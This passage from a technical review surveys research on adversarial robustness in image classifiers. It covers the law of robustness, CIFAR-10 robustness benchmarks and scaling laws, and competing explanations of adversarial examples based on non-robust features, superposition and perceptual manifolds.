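The small networks that Mądry and colleagues could not train against PGD suggest another obstacle. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, calculated how many parameters a model needs to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the L2 change in the input that causes it. A model with p parameters that fits m examples more closely than the noise in their labels allows must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

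√(mn/p),

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for how close the fit is. Inputs here have a length of about 1. With roughly m parameters, enough for an exact fit in general, the constant is at least about √n. Keeping it near 1 takes about mn parameters. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, that is about 150 million.

The proof first bounds the probability that one fixed function fits random labels. In a concentrated space, a function with Lipschitz constant L is almost constant over most inputs, so it cannot easily fit both labels. The probability that it fits all m examples is at most about exp(−mn/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. For at least one of them to have a fair chance of fitting, p must be at least about mn/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

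The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise, that the weights are not extremely large and that the inputs come from a concentrated distribution or a mixture of such distributions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends it to more kinds of data and to models with several outputs. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses weights of unlimited size, a case Bubeck and Sellke left open. Stopping training before the training error drops below the noise level might avoid the law's limit, but compressing a large smooth network into a small one does not.

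Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness on new inputs. A model with m(n + 1) parameters can fit the training data about as smoothly as the law permits merely by memorising each example and putting a smooth bump around it.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with practice in a calculation they call highly speculative. If MNIST digits vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, the law implies that a robust network needs one to ten million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy became high at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about three million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robust networks of the time had between 100 million and one billion. Robust ImageNet models might therefore have been missing simply because nobody had trained a large enough network.

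### CIFAR-10 since 2017

The public leaderboard RobustBench tracks progress in adversarial training. It scores models with AutoAttack, which is usually stronger than the 2017 attack. All figures in this paragraph are for an L∞ budget of 8/255. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 59.53% for a 2019 model that Carmon and colleagues trained with additional unlabelled images. *Auto-ART* (2026) reproduces RobustBench's figures for two later models by Gowal and colleagues. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues beat the record that Peng and colleagues had set with a modified architecture.

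| Year | Model | Unaltered (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues (PGD) | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | – | 59.53 |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Robust accuracy rose by 28 percentage points in seven years, with about half the gain in the first two. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, so a trade-off between the two cannot have been the main limit on these models. Much of the later progress came with more data, as Schmidt and colleagues would have predicted. The 2024 model was trained on 500 million samples, with seven synthetic images for every real one. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still described networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision.

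To see where this progress leads, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the results with a scaling law,

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are constants that they estimated. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E remains. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The fitted law accurately predicted results for two image generators that they had left out of the fit.

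It also showed that earlier groups had used computation inefficiently. A network with 79 million parameters and more training images did about one percentage point better than a previous record holder with 267 million parameters, using the same amount of training computation. Network size therefore did not limit robustness, at least on CIFAR-10 with that amount of computation.

With perfect synthetic images and unlimited resources, the law predicts a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The record model used a little over 10²¹ operations. The 90% figure therefore extrapolates the fitted curve over nearly nine orders of magnitude, and a small error in the curve could change it considerably.

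### Images that people also misread

Bartoldson and colleagues then examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, tried to label them. The people labelled about 64% correctly on average, at least 21 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would label all the other test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

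They classed 727 of the images as invalid because too few of the four labellers recognised the original object. Some of these images showed nothing clear. In 39% of the 727, or nearly 3% of the test set, most of the labellers made the same wrong choice as the network, so the attack had in effect turned the object into a different one. A change of 8/255 apparently moved these images from one class to another, although the unaltered images that Yang and colleagues measured were much further apart. A classifier that agreed with people about every altered image would therefore score below 100% on this benchmark.

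Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy is 96.46%. The study is small, and its labellers knew the project. The attacks targeted the network rather than the people, so the human figures do not measure robust accuracy as defined for networks. Even so, invalid images account for only part of the model's errors, and a gap of about 17 percentage points remains.

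There is less evidence on ImageNet. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues, who fooled people with small L2 changes to ImageNet photographs, particularly changes made by attacking a robust network. The benchmark may therefore contain some invalid images too, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how many. Of the 30 robust ImageNet models in *VanillaBench*, 29 used no additional training data, so their results provide little evidence of what the large datasets that helped on CIFAR-10 would achieve on ImageNet.

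### What a plateau can show

If robust accuracy stopped rising at 75 or 90%, a better classifier could still exist. All the models in the table are convolutional networks trained with some form of adversarial training, and a different method might do better with the same images. The measured figures are also only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

A plateau is more informative when researchers know which resource has stopped helping. In 2018, the large performance gap between training and test images suggested a shortage of data. In the scaling experiments, networks saw nearly every synthetic image only once, so they had little opportunity to memorise them, and the remaining errors need another explanation. Invalid images explain some of these errors. The rest could come from the architecture, the training method or flaws in the synthetic images, and the fitted constant E does not separate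 these causes.

Bartoldson and colleagues varied network size and the amount and quality of the data, but used one family of networks, one training method and one dataset. Any ceiling in their scaling law therefore applies only to that combination. They expect more efficient algorithms and better architectures to raise robustness further, though not to 100% while the benchmark includes invalid images.

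## What trained networks respond to

The scaling experiments do not show what a network responds to when it labels a slightly altered image of a dog "cat". Researchers have tested three possible explanations on trained networks. The perturbation may contain real evidence for "cat" that people cannot see. The network may store so many concepts in so few dimensions that evidence about one affects the others. Or it may label a vast range of inputs "cat", most of which look like noise.

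### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain patterns that really do predict the label but that an attacker can reverse with a small change. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if

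average of y · f(x) > 0,

and robustly useful if the average stays positive under attack:

average of min y · f(x + δ) > 0, where the minimum is over all allowed δ.

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust.

The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues has features of both kinds. Its strong feature averages 0.90, which falls only to 0.84 when an attacker can change every value by 0.06. The mean of the 10,000 weak features, rescaled to a variance of 1, averages 0.95 without an attacker and −0.95 with one. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so nothing in it keeps a network from using the weak features. It also doesn't favor ears or a tail over an equally useful pattern that people can't see.

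### The relabelling experiment

To show that real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that all seem to have the wrong label.

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target label for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "dog" always becoming "cat".
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the network give the image its target label. The L2 budget was 0.5, or about 0.009 per value if spread evenly.
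4. Replace the image's original label with the target label.
5. Train a new network on the relabelled images, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* reports these accuracies on the unaltered test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 (%) | Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
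| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

A person could learn nothing useful from the randomly relabelled images, yet the new CIFAR-10 network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must have contained information about the target class that also occurs in real images of that class.

Some of that information may be robust. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint robust cues in the perturbations could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy with random targets. Fixed targets are a stricter test, because every image labelled "cat" still looks like a dog. A network that learned from the visible object would call real dogs cats and score poorly. The 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets is therefore good evidence that the network also learned from the perturbations.

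Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they altered a random image until it produced the same response in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network, then gave it the training image's label. A network trained normally on these images had good accuracy and some robustness at an L2 budget of 0.25. When they made the images with a normally trained network instead, the network trained on them had almost no robustness.

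This second result is weaker than it first seemed. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with an L∞ budget of 8/255, which allows an L2 change up to seven times as large as in the original. Ordinary training on the "robust" images gave a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude that the images still contained non-robust features. If so, the result is consistent with the feature account, but nobody has yet shown that removing non-robust features from a dataset can replace adversarial training.

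### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing about the target class. He trained eleven networks of the same design from different random starting weights and attacked one of them. Each step of the attack moves the image towards the target label on that network and towards the correct label on the other ten. This should cancel out any pattern that all the networks have learned to associate with the target.

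The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. For the last two columns, Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment, shifting each label to the next one on the list. A network that learned only from the visible objects would do well on the shifted labels.

| Attack | Fools the first network (%) | Transfers to a new network (%) | Relabelled training, correct labels (%) | Relabelled training, shifted labels (%) |
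|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |

The new attack fooled the first network almost as often as PGD, but its examples rarely transferred, and training on them produced a network whose predictions matched the visible objects. Adversarial examples without useful features therefore exist close to nearly every image. Even with PGD, the new network's predictions matched the visible object more often than the perturbation in this test. For L2 changes of up to 2.5, they matched the perturbation more often, so the strength of the original result depends on the attack.

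Nakkiran also constructed a task that he thinks has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But when he trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on almost every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile while fitting the wrong labels.

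Ilyas and colleagues replied that adversarial examples would remain even after researchers fixed such faults, as long as networks used non-robust features. They said they had never claimed that useful features were the only cause. This is a reasonable defence, but it implies that their paper's title overstates the case.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network and compared the copies' average output on an image before and after the attack. If the output changed as much as it would between real images with the two labels, they counted the perturbation as altering features of the data. If it hardly changed, they called the example an "adversarial bug", a blind spot of one network. Weak attacks on ordinary networks produced many bugs, while stronger attacks mostly altered features.

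Bugs are also more fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept their target label, but 86% of examples designed not to transfer reverted to the original label. Adversarial training protected against both kinds. On CIFAR-10, attacks on adversarially trained networks needed a budget of about 32/255, four times the usual one, to alter features substantially.

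### More concepts than dimensions

The relabelling experiment shows that some perturbations contain useful information, but not how networks become so sensitive to them. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in how networks store concepts.

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space of its own. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. A layer with d numbers has room for only d perpendicular directions, so a network that needs more concepts must let some directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition, provided the network can still recover roughly how active each concept is. If concept i has direction vᵢ, with length 1, and activity aᵢ, then the reading for concept j is

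aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every i other than j.

The sum is interference from the other concepts. It is usually small because an ordinary input activates few concepts at once, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur in real data.

Suppose a network must identify the largest of four inputs but has only two dimensions to store them in. It stores inputs 1 and 3 in opposite directions along one dimension, and inputs 2 and 4 in opposite directions along the other. The reading for input 1 is then x₁ − x₃, and the reading for input 2 is x₂ − x₄.

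| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Altered | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 2 | 1 |

Changing each input by 0.03 makes the network answer 2, although input 1 is still the largest. Half of the effect comes from inputs 3 and 4, which should not affect the comparison. With four perpendicular directions, each reading would equal its input, and the attacker could not change the answer without changing which input is largest.

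Stevinson and colleagues trained small linear networks on tasks of this kind, in which the correct label is the class with the most evidence. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget they tried. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. Networks with five dimensions still had a robust accuracy of 33.5% with twenty classes, so the number of classes alone does not explain the drop.

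The theory also predicts that the best L2 attack for moving the answer from class s to class t changes each input in proportion to vᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ), where wₛ and wₜ are the directions the network uses to read out the two classes. Perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with 0 for random directions.

### Interference in image classifiers

To run a test on real images, Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer, a common type of image network. An attack that changed the network's answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship". They measured how well the overlap between class directions predicted such changes in the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, at an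 L∞ budget of 2/255.

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Accuracy, attacked (%) | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6 | 11.5 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 12.9 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 13.4 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1 | 13.8 | 0.16 |

Overlap between classes predicted the side effects well in the narrowest layers. A similar pattern appeared without a narrow layer when stronger weight decay, which discourages large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network used.

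However, removing the compression did not make the networks robust. Accuracy under attack was nearly the same at every width, whereas in the synthetic task it depended strongly on compression. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images did improve with width. But it also suggests that overlap between classes in the final layer did not make these networks fragile. Superposition in earlier layers might be responsible, but this experiment did not control it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, and their synthetic results support that.

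### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues start from the network's answers and ask how many kinds of input receive a given label. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as

{x ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ : p(c | x) > 0.9},

the set of all inputs to which the network gives that label with a probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they start from an image of random noise, follow the gradient that raises the probability of c, and stop once it exceeds 0.9. They then estimate the set's dimension in two ways.

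The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal components:

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

Variances of 4, 1, 1 and 0 give a dimension of 36/18 = 2, and equal variances in every direction give the full input dimension. The other method compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, a fraction μ^(−d) of the samples have a second distance more than μ times the first. Half the samples therefore have a ratio above 1.41 in two dimensions, but only above 1.035 in twenty. This method underestimates high dimensions without an enormous number of samples, so its large estimates are lower bounds.

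| Set of images | Input dimension | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| ImageNet, photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | – |
| ImageNet, ordinary network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – |

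The samples from ordinary networks look like noise. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, gave similar results, with a participation ratio above 135,000 for both "a photo of a bedroom" and a string of gibberish.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a manifold with very many dimensions fills so much of the input space that every image lies close to it. They expected more robust networks to have lower-dimensional manifolds, and found this pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Lower-dimensional manifolds were also further from random noise. In the most robust networks, people could recognise samples from a few of the lowest-dimensional classes, such as horse, dog and deer.

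### Does high dimension cause the vulnerability?

The causal argument relies on a toy model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid with d dimensions. The ellipsoid's centre and the starting image are both random points in the n-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from the image to the ellipsoid is about

(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square radius. The first term is the distance in directions the ellipsoid does not extend into, and it shrinks as d grows. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions and roughly the volume estimated for an ordinary network's manifold.

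That is still much too far to explain actual attacks, because changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3. Dimension can affect distance in the model, but something else must bring the manifolds of real networks so close to photographs.

Dimension also predicts distance poorly when the set's size and position are unknown. A tiny ball has the same participation ratio as a huge one. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier for half-black and half-white images is a clearer counterexample. The images it classifies as "white" vary in all 10,000 dimensions, while the real images of that class vary in only 5,000, yet the classifier is robust to small changes.

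The sampling method creates a further problem. A network's probabilities vary continuously with its input, so if an image is above the threshold, all sufficiently similar images are too. Strictly speaking, every network's manifold therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions, and the estimates describe how the samples spread out. The samples began as noise in which each value has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.08, and the variances of the samples from ordinary networks cluster around 0.1. This suggests that the samples are mostly the original noise with a small perturbation added. If so, the high dimension is partly a consequence of the vulnerability, because a small change to almost any noise is enough to make a vulnerable network label it confidently.

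The 90% threshold may also affect the comparison between networks. When robust networks classify a test image correctly, they typically give the correct label a probability of only 60–70%, so the threshold selects inputs that they label with unusual confidence. Ordinary networks often give the correct label 95% or more, so they often exceed the threshold on normal test images.

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs and found that the distances closely tracked those from noise, which addresses the concern that noise is a special case. This result does not establish the cause of vulnerability, because the distance from a photograph to another class's manifold is a measure of vulnerability. A better test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional manifolds without using adversarial examples, then check whether they became more robust.

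### Transfer, robust networks and larger images

The feature account explains transfer most directly. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn some of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features can fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five types of network on the relabelled images with fixed targets. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original perturbations. Nakkiran's examples fit the same pattern, since they didn't transfer and the new network learned nothing useful from them.

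Superposition explains transfer by similarities in how networks arrange their concepts. If two networks use the same arrangement, even if one is a rotated version of the other, the same perturbation works best against both. In the synthetic task, transfer rose from 5% when the inputs were independent to 33% when they were correlated in pairs, and to 98% when correlations across all the classes forced the networks into nearly identical arrangements. Stevinson and colleagues did not report transfer rates for image classifiers, but they found that those networks' arrangements were similar across training runs.

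High-dimensional manifolds alone don't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The "cat" manifolds of two networks could both lie close to a picture of a dog but in different directions, so a perturbation that reached one would miss the other.

All three accounts are compatible with adversarial training. Depending on the account, it could stop a network from relying on non-robust features, reduce harmful interference, or shrink the manifold. Only the last two accounts need the network to change anything besides which features it uses. Stevinson and colleagues leave the effect of adversarial training on interference to future work. Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features cannot explain why the whole manifold shrinks. That objection seems weak, because a network that stops responding to faint patterns should also stop giving confident labels to noise that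 contains them.

The accounts differ more clearly on larger images. Extra detail can add non-robust features, which would help explain why Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues could fool networks with a smaller perturbation per pixel at higher resolutions. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that enlarging images by copying pixels, which adds no new features, also made ordinary networks more vulnerable. The feature account must therefore be combined with an explanation based on training. Superposition makes no direct prediction about image size, because it depends on the number of concepts relative to the width of the layer. The manifold account fits the near-full dimensions found on ImageNet, but it does not predict how large a perturbation must be.

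Non-robust features and superposition can both occur in one network. Photographs contain many faint patterns that help with classification, and a network that learns a large number of them may have to store them in overlapping directions. This could produce a high-dimensional manifold that includes any noise image containing the right faint patterns. The two explanations conflict only over what makes a particular feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to how easily an attacker can reverse the pattern in the image. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations in a large image classifier.
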